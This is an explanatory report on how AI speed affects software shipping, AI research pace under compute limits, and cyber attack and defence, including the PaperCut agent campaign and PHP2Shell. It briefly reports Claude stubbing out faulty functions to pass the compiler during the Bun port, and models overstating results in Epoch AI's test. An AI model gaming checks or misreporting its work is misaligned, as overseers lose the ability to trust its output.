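Suppose a calendar app shows some meetings an hour late after the clocks change. A programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it and records the correction as a *commit*, a small labelled change that anyone can later undo. A server compiles the program and runs its tests. If they pass, the programmer opens a *pull request*, asking colleagues to check the change and merge it into the main version. Later the team packages this change with others as a numbered *release*, and users install it when they get round to it.

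An AI can write a software fix in minutes. Compiling and testing it don't require people, but the server limits how fast they run. Review happens at machine speed only if the team lets software do it, and people usually decide when to release. After release, the program's success depends on whether people hear of it and want it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured AI's effect at each of these stages. They combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when each developer began using AI tools. Developers may adopt a tool because they are having a busy month, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year also made the comparison group less likely to include people who were using AI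 privately.

The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by 140 percent once developers added interactive agents, and by 180 percent with all three. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each measure.

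| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The first row means little by itself, because seventeen times as much code doesn't make a program seventeen times as useful. The drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases is more informative, because a pull request is already work that somebody considers finished.

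Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the later stages, where people's work has not sped up. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. At one or above, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of 0.25 is fairly close to zero, so extra code adds little unless people also do more reviewing and releasing.

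The researchers also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, sharply on the App Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, judging by ratings and downloads, and a growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The data can't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or people need longer to discover the good ones.

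Part of the gap may close with time. Quartz (2026) points out that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the code they wrote may not have shipped yet. The study also leaves out software that companies keep private, which is a large share of the industry.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies developers at a company that sells customer-support software, where the researchers had access to private code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company paid for as much AI use as they wanted. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after that developer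 started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not explain all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate, which excludes the effects of anything that changed output across the whole company in a given month, is a gain of 46 percent. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and the gain grew over many months of use. Because developers chose when to start, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

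The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reverts don't reveal unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, or about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author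 in the same month.

The company kept its speed partly by not waiting for human reviewers, and so far it has no obvious reason to regret that. But the study can't show how many faults those reviewers would have found.

AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44 percent in those started since 2022 compared with about 12 percent in older ones. The 12 percent gain is too small to rule out chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead of age. Or older code may depend more on decisions that nobody wrote down, which an AI can't look up however fast it thinks.

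The evidence from public code is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI and found traces of AI use in 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the period. The true share is probably higher, since many people leave no trace of the tools they use. People reviewed AI-written requests less often than other requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few very active people accounted for it.

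### The Bun port

Software development can go much faster when a good test of success already exists. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

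Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At first none of the code worked, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. They then ran Bun's tests and fixed whatever failed. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

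The tests made this possible. They are in TypeScript, so they work the same way whatever language Bun is written in, and on Linux they make almost 1.4 million checks. Together with the old program, they specified nearly everything the new one had to do. Nobody needed to ask users what they wanted, and one person could decide to accept the result. The work also split easily into files, so 64 copies of Claude could share it. For that reason, the 33-fold difference between a year and 11 days doesn't measure how much faster Claude thinks than an engineer.

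Hardware still caused delays. Slow disk access sometimes froze everything for minutes, some tests took over a minute each, and the machine crashed several times after running out of disk space. Claude also began removing compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. The compiler accepts empty functions, so Sumner had to tell the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds.

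Even 1.4 million checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of finished builds, so the file was never added.

Sumner merged the new code on 14 May but wasn't confident enough to release it. The team did 11 rounds of security review and began testing Bun around the clock with unusual inputs. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code used the Rust version from 17 June, but on 19 July Willison noted that Bun's developers had not yet put it in a regular release. That was 66 days after the merge, six times as long as the port itself took. If a port by hand had needed the same 66 days afterwards, AI would have cut the total from 431 days to 77, a factor of less than six. Some of the 66 days went into other improvements,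 so checking alone caused a shorter delay.

Sumner's estimate that a port by hand would take a year is a guess, and programmers can badly misjudge how long work takes. Quartz cites a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which developers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. That trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than those of 2026. More importantly, Sumner's team would never have spent a year on the port, because without AI they would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

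### Why AI research waits for experiments

AI now writes much of the code at AI companies. In 2024 Google's chief executive said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on the following month. In AI research, though, code is mainly a way to try out ideas.

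Suppose a researcher thinks that a model would learn better if its training texts came in a different order. Because no proof can settle this, the researcher has to train one model with the old order and another with the new one, then compare how well they predict text that neither was trained on. Training may take an hour for a tiny model and several weeks for a large one. Random variation can hide a small improvement, so the researcher may have to repeat the comparison.

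Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at a company and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in thinking. The company had enough extra hardware to run the copies, but its compute for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. The interviewees guessed that AI progress would then be about 2 to 20 times as fast.

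Most of them said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run, and one said their experiments already had to queue for compute. Extra thinking would still help remove bugs, stop unpromising runs early and design more informative experiments. They disagreed about how much better the designs could get. One argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how well anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing better could help a lot.

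Small experiments should gain the most, because researchers often spend longer writing the code for them than running them. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2. A company that relied on quick, small tests would miss such methods.

The interviewers spoke to five people they already knew, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

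### A formula with a ceiling

If AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware, the result would be what Forethought calls a *software intelligence explosion*. A limit on compute might prevent it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use to relate output to labour and machinery:

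*Y* = [*α* *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is compute and *L* is the amount of thinking. The weight *α* sets the relative importance of compute and thinking, and Forethought sets it to one half so that they count equally. The parameter *ρ* controls how well one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, increasing only one of them can raise the pace of progress only up to a ceiling.

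If *ρ* = −0.2 and compute stays at its present level, *K* = 1, then *L*^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *Y* approaches (1/2)^(−5) = 32. Progress could therefore never be more than about 30 times as fast as now, however many AI researchers a company added and however fast they thought. With *ρ* = −1, the formula becomes the one for speeding up a job that is half thinking, and the ceiling is 2. The table shows the pace for other values.

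| *ρ* | 10 times the thinking | 900 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

Economists' estimates of *ρ* for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research group Epoch AI, which has argued that compute could stop an intelligence explosion, used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing. The interviews hardly narrow the range, because for a 900-fold increase in thinking, a pace of 2 corresponds to a *ρ* of −1 and a pace of 20 to about −0.07.

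In the same terms, Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 for software corresponds to a *ρ* of −3. With equal weights, that gives a ceiling of 1.26, far lower than any in the table. But the scarce input in their study is human effort, and a company can replace some of that with AI, as He and colleagues observed with reviewing. A substitute for a training run is much harder to find. Forethought mentions that an unlimited number of AIs could in principle work through a training run's calculations in their own reasoning, but this would be extremely wasteful in practice because those AIs need chips too.

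### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Forethought doubts that the formula applies to AI research with a *ρ* as low as −0.2. One reason is that the studies behind the estimates typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking.

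Estimates of *ρ* also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. A factory whose workforce suddenly doubles may not have enough machines, but over several years its managers can find ways to work with fewer machines per person. AI research might adapt to plentiful thinking in the same way, and Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could make the change in days or weeks.

Another argument is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If a better algorithm trains an equally good model with half the compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't let a company run more of those. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, making such experiments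 scarcer, yet algorithms kept improving. This shows that large experiments are not strictly necessary, but not that progress would continue with fixed hardware, since total compute grew enormously over the same decade.

After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, Forethought also considers a maximum speedup below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This argument is weaker than the others because it rests on intuitions about a situation nobody has experienced. Finally, AI can improve by several routes, and some need few large experiments, such as building better software around a finished model or having AIs write better training data. Limited compute would stop progress only if it held back every route.

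The author's best guess is a *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. Forethought measures progress by *effective compute*, which counts savings from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

The formula treats thinking and compute as separate inputs, but AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company must divide its chips between thinking and experiments. The interviewers avoided this problem by assuming extra hardware for the copies.

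### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though researchers had more compute as well.

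If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of a researcher's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much thinking as before. The formula would then give a pace between 1.6 times (at *ρ* = −1) and 2.0 times (at *ρ* = 0) the old one. An agent's hour is probably worth less than a researcher's. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measurements might suggest.

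Events at OpenAI in August also suggest that its researchers would use more compute if they had it. The company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute used for reinforcement learning on them (training by trial and reward) fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers increased their use of compute on other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments worth running.

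According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, METR's outside assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 indicates that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research there without running into a compute limit. Davidson concludes that this rules out the strictest views of the bottleneck, but that compute could still become a limit later. The formula supports both points. At a *ρ* of −1, no amount of thinking could quite double the pace. At any value from −0.4 to 0, doubling it takes about four to five times as much thinking, so a doubling doesn't show whether the pace has a sixfold ceiling or none.

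AI labour may not have caused the speedup. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, whose record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

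Even a true doubling in the pace of algorithm research would not double the pace of AI progress, which also depends on chip factories and investors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips give 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The estimate is the product of these three gains, rounded down. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would become nine times as efficient in a year, and effective compute would grow about 30-fold. A year's worth of growth at the old rate would then take a little over eight months.

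*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses results that OpenAI published for 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The paper's logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

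This doesn't mean that research has become seven times as fast, because loss also depends on how much compute goes into training. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it succeeded in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a larger supply of compute almost at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but the explanation fits the timing and requires no contribution from AIs doing research.

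Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which discusses loss as a possible basis for limits on AI development, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the acceleration is also missing from two broader indexes of capability. To explain the gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use a longer output.

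A more direct test is to ask an AI for a research result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) challenged two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, likewise found that agents competing to speed up the training of a small model combined known techniques and invented no fundamentally new method.

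The models in Epoch AI's test had compute for experiments and could think quickly, so a lack of compute or speed may not explain the result. They may have lacked a good enough idea, as in the search for high-rank elliptic curves, but in this case each further attempt would also have needed its own training run.

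## Why does speed matter so much in cyber attack and defence?

Cyber attack and defence take place almost entirely inside computers, as mathematics and software development do. But they always involve an opponent, so delay does more harm than it would to a mathematical proof, which is still valid a month later. A patch that arrives a month late is little use to a company that attackers broke into in the first week.

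The contest over a software flaw usually starts when somebody discovers that a program mishandles certain input in a way that could let an outsider run commands on the machine. The developers write a patch and publish it with a warning. Attackers, who often learn of the flaw from that warning, write an exploit and look for machines still running the old version. Meanwhile, the owners of those machines have to hear about the patch, check that it won't break anything, and install it. If attackers find the flaw before the developers do, they can use it before any patch exists.

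### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which an exploit exists and a given machine still lacks the patch. If both sides learn of the flaw at the same moment, its length is

exposure window = patching time − exploit-writing time

Patching time here includes writing the patch and installing it on that machine. If the result is negative, the owner finished patching before the exploit existed, so there is no window.

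Suppose a hospital patches its website ten days after a flaw becomes known.

| Exploit-writing time | Exposure window |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days |
| 4 hours | 9.8 days |
| 4 minutes | Just under 10 days |

Cutting the exploit-writing time from seven days to four hours, a 42-fold speedup, more than triples the window. A further 60-fold speedup, to four minutes, adds less than four hours. By then the hospital's delay accounts for almost all of the window, and even an attacker who wrote exploits instantly would gain only four more minutes.

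Attackers can still gain by attacking more targets at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the same program and install the patch at a steady rate over 20 days. One attacker who works around the clock and needs two hours for each break-in can break into 12 organisations a day, or at most 240 before everyone has patched. A hundred attackers sharing the exploit can break into 50 an hour, reaching about 980 within the first day. One attacker who needed just over a minute for each break-in would reach the same number, so either faster thinking or more copies of the attacker could produce this result.

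### The PaperCut campaign

An attack in 2026 followed this pattern closely. PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage printers. On 27 August it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started working on the same flaws with AI agents that used an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reconstructed the timeline.

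| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign begins, with 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems entered |
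| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

By the end, the attacker had entered at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, as well as some organisations that GreyNoise couldn't name. Schools and other educational bodies ran 204 of the systems, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are in education.

The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours. An owner who installed the patch on 6 September, ten days after its release, was exposed to this attacker for about six days. If the attacker had needed a week to write the exploit, that owner would have patched in time. Taking four minutes instead of four hours would have gained the attacker only that one afternoon. The attacker could have gained much more by starting when the patch came out on 27 August, more than four days before the first break-in. Writing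 the patch faster wouldn't have helped owners against this attacker, because the patch was already available and their exposure came entirely from the time they took to install it.

The attacker's agents entered eleven organisations in 26 seconds, or one every 2.4 seconds. Hundreds of agents were running at the same time, so this rate doesn't show how fast any one of them was thinking. The rate also fell after the initial burst. The agents entered 78 organisations in the first hour, but would have entered about 1,500 if they had kept up that rate.

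Entering one system is much easier than taking over a whole network. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but they gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes. However, the attacker left many victims alone for days after entering, so the low number isn't evidence that the other networks could have resisted a takeover.

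GreyNoise's researchers told SC Media that the overwhelming majority of the operation's tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. This autonomy reduced accuracy. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 systems in those countries. An attacker can usually tolerate such mistakes, but a defender whose agents disconnected the wrong 20 machines might stop a hospital from treating patients. Defenders therefore have more reason to make their agents wait for a person's approval.

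### The race after a break-in

After entering a machine, attackers usually look for passwords, move to more valuable machines and copy data. Defenders try to notice the intrusion and cut it off. If attackers take over the network in seven minutes and the defenders respond after an hour, the attackers have full control for 53 minutes.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026*, dated 1 October, found that AI has cut parts of an attack from "days to minutes". In *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Coker (2026) explains that these parts are finding credentials, moving between machines and copying data out, so the figure doesn't measure how quickly attackers write exploits. Microsoft also found that attackers got in by exploiting publicly reachable applications in 24 percent of incidents in 2026, up from 15 percent in 2025. Coker considers AI tools for finding flaws a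 likely cause, but a growing share doesn't by itself show that such attacks became faster or more frequent.

According to Security Affairs, an earlier edition of Microsoft's report put the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation at 14 days. The four-hour figure for PaperCut isn't directly comparable, because the 14 days include time before anyone had started on an exploit. Measured from the announcement, the attacker in the PaperCut campaign took a little over four days, about three times as fast as the old average. Raj Samani, chief scientist at the security company Rapid7, described a similar change to HTN (2026) in March, saying that exploitation now tends to take days instead of weeks.

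Other investigators have reported similar speeds for whole intrusions. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who used AI agents to breach a company's network in under ten hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that this kind of work used to take weeks. Rapid7, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. GreyNoise also sells security services, but its minute-by-minute record is harder to dismiss than a general estimate.

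Defenders can automate much of their response at this stage. At one American high school, the PaperCut attacker went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes. A technician who read an alert after ten minutes would have been too late, but a program that disconnected the machine within one minute would have been in time. Disconnecting a machine requires no new patch or physical work. The main drawback is that a program reacting this quickly will sometimes disconnect a machine that is behaving normally.

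Ordinary precautions, which specialists call *hardening*, don't depend on the defender's speed during an attack because they are already in place when it begins. They include filtering suspicious web traffic, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and giving each account only the access it needs. A web firewall blocked the PaperCut attacker at least once, and GreyNoise concludes that hardening still matters against attackers who use AI. Microsoft (2026) likewise calls stronger logins and tighter control of privileged accounts the best safeguards. Neither measures how many attacks these precautions stop. Unlike a patch, a limit on what an account may do works equally well against fast and slow attackers, unless the attacker finds a way around it.

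### PHP2Shell

In the PaperCut case, attackers were exploiting the flaws before a patch existed. By contrast, defenders had a long head start on two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The two are known together as PHP2Shell, and either could let an outsider run commands on a web server under the right conditions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how the project handled them.

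A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. PHP's security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree which drawback to accept. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands, so other work seemed more urgent, and the fix stalled and restarted over many months.

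On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP. Twelve days later, on 11 August, Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits Calif's exploits partly to AI. The repair became the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. Before publishing the patches, the project gave them in confidence to the largest web hosting companies, so that a large share of websites would be safe before attackers learned of the flaws.

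The plan largely worked, although the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the intended release. The project published emergency patches the next day. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Taking a website offline ends its exposure to attack within minutes, but also makes it unavailable to its users.

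At least one attacker already knew about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Attempts multiplied after the release, and by the morning of 26 October one laboratory had counted more than 50,000, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Yet SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation by that afternoon, and no widespread exploitation. A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers the researcher had deliberately made easy to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits had written a much more reliable exploit,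 which its chief executive said worked on standard configurations, but the company kept it private.

Writing an exploit that works once is evidently much easier than writing one that works everywhere. The whole security industry was using AI to work on PHP2Shell that week, and the attackers presumably had AI too, but five days of fast thinking didn't lead to a mass attack. Whittaker credits the early patches and the difficulty of exploiting these particular flaws, and warns that defenders may be less lucky next time.

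Later accounts disagree about the damage. The headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), published on 4 November, describes an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. Between those two articles, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a further flaw that reopened the same route into PHP servers, so owners who had patched their servers in October had to secure them again.

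### The value of a head start

PHP2Shell shows why the simple formula needs another term. If defenders learn of a flaw before attackers do, their head start shortens the window:

exposure window = patching time − exploit-writing time − head start

The hospital that takes ten days to patch is never exposed if it gets a ten-day head start, even if the attacker writes the exploit instantly. PHP's developers had 67 days between Calif's report and the first recorded attempt to exploit the flaw. A hosting company that received and installed the confidential patch in that time was never exposed to the attempts that followed, but a small website that had to wait for the public release was exposed for at least four days, however quickly its owner acted.

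AI may make such head starts shorter. Calif and OpenAI found the same problem independently, and another security company, Wiz, reported a way to exploit it 13 days later. If three groups of defenders can find a flaw within two weeks, an attacker with similar tools might find it too. But this is weak evidence of how quickly attackers would find it, because PHP was receiving unusual attention at the time. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, and the first sign that any attacker knew of them came more than two months after Calif's report.

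### Finding flaws, repairing them and installing the patches

The defenders' work has three stages, and faster thinking helps each of them to a different extent.

The speed of finding flaws depends mostly on the speed of thinking, since the code is already on the computer and exploits can be tried on a test copy. PHP's developers scanned their code with Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, and they use an OpenAI system to check whether reported flaws and exploits are real. In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (July 2026), Microsoft announced changes to how it handles Windows flaws.

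But more searching also produces more false alarms. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI can also help sort reports by testing them and grouping those with the same cause. A report with a working exploit is quicker to judge than one that only describes a possible problem.

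Repairing a flaw can be equally quick. If a program doesn't check the length of a message, an AI can draft the missing check, run the program's tests and attach the patch to its report. A developer then only has to review a few lines. A draft helps much less when the hard part is choosing between repairs. In 2024, PHP's team already had several possible repairs but disagreed about which to use, so a faster programmer would not have helped. According to the PHP Foundation, a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. The team is now moving from consensus to majority decisions, which could save months.

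Installation depends least on thinking. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how server operators spent the day of the PHP release finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch, and how to tell whether it had worked. An AI with access to all of an organisation's machines could answer these questions in minutes. But somebody has to give it that access, decide when each server can restart, and deal with any program the new version breaks. Nine days after the release, Whittaker still put the number of unpatched websites and servers in the millions. PHP is part of so many products, run by so many separate owners, that no single organisation can update it everywhere.

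### Does speed favour attackers?

To see whether speed favours attackers, we can split the hospital's ten days into three for the developers to write the patch and seven for the hospital to install it. The attacker still needs seven days to write an exploit. The table shows what happens when some of these three parties use AI that makes them 50 times as fast.

| Situation | Writing the patch | Installing it | Writing the exploit | Exposure window |
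|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works at human speed | 3 days | 7 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Only the attacker speeds up | 3 days | 7 days | 3.4 hours | 9.9 days |
| The attacker and the developers speed up | 1.4 hours | 7 days | 3.4 hours | 6.9 days |
| Both speed up, and installation is automatic | 1.4 hours | 2 hours | 3.4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Both speed up, and the defenders start a week early | 1.4 hours | 7 days | 3.4 hours | None |

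If the attacker and the developers both become 50 times as fast, the window more than doubles, from three days to almost seven, because all of the attacker's work speeds up but only part of the defenders' work does. In this sense, faster thinking favours attackers even when both sides have equally good AI. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever installation takes much longer than writing an exploit with AI.

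The attacker's advantage almost disappears if installing an update takes only two hours. Many owners could achieve that by letting their software update itself. They could also use software that its developer runs for them, so that one installation protects every customer. PaperCut offers a cloud version, but the campaign hit products that customers ran on their own machines.

But installing updates automatically also carries risks. A faulty update can stop every machine on the same day, and an attacker who tampers with one can reach all of its users. Microsoft expects supply-chain attacks through open-source software, the shared components that other programs rely on, to be among the most significant threats of the coming year. Some machines, such as a medical scanner in the middle of an examination, also can't restart whenever a patch arrives. Their operators may have to rely on hardening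 them and disconnecting them from the internet instead.

In the longer run, defenders have an advantage in finding flaws. Developers can search a program before they release it, when attackers have nothing to attack, and any flaw they remove then has no exposure window. Attackers can't get the same benefit by searching harder, because each flaw that defenders repair is one fewer for every attacker.

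This advantage is much smaller for software already in use. Attackers can search old code as easily as defenders can, and open-source code such as PHP's is available to both. Many widely used programs also have few people to repair them. According to Whittaker, reports of flaws in PHP are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. AI may shrink the stock of old flaws over several years, but attackers could benefit first because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Programmers may also be adding new flaws. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, developers who used AI agents wrote about 17 times as much code, and nobody knows yet whether AI will find flaws in such code faster than it creates them.

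Speed makes the least difference for owners who never install patches, because even a slow attacker can get in eventually. Some of the PaperCut victims still hadn't repaired flaws catalogued in 2021, which gave attackers almost five years to write an exploit. Faster attacks do the most harm to owners who install patches a week or two after release, which was often soon enough when exploits took two weeks to appear.

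## What does speed buy in trading, persuasion and other online work?

Traders and political campaigners also do much of their work online, and their success depends on other people. Extra speed helps traders because they have to act before their rivals do. Campaigners have to change the minds of voters, who read and think at human speed, so working faster helps only as far as voters can keep up.

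### How traders race

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Many firms that do this are *market makers*, which offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the *spread*, for being ready to trade at any time.

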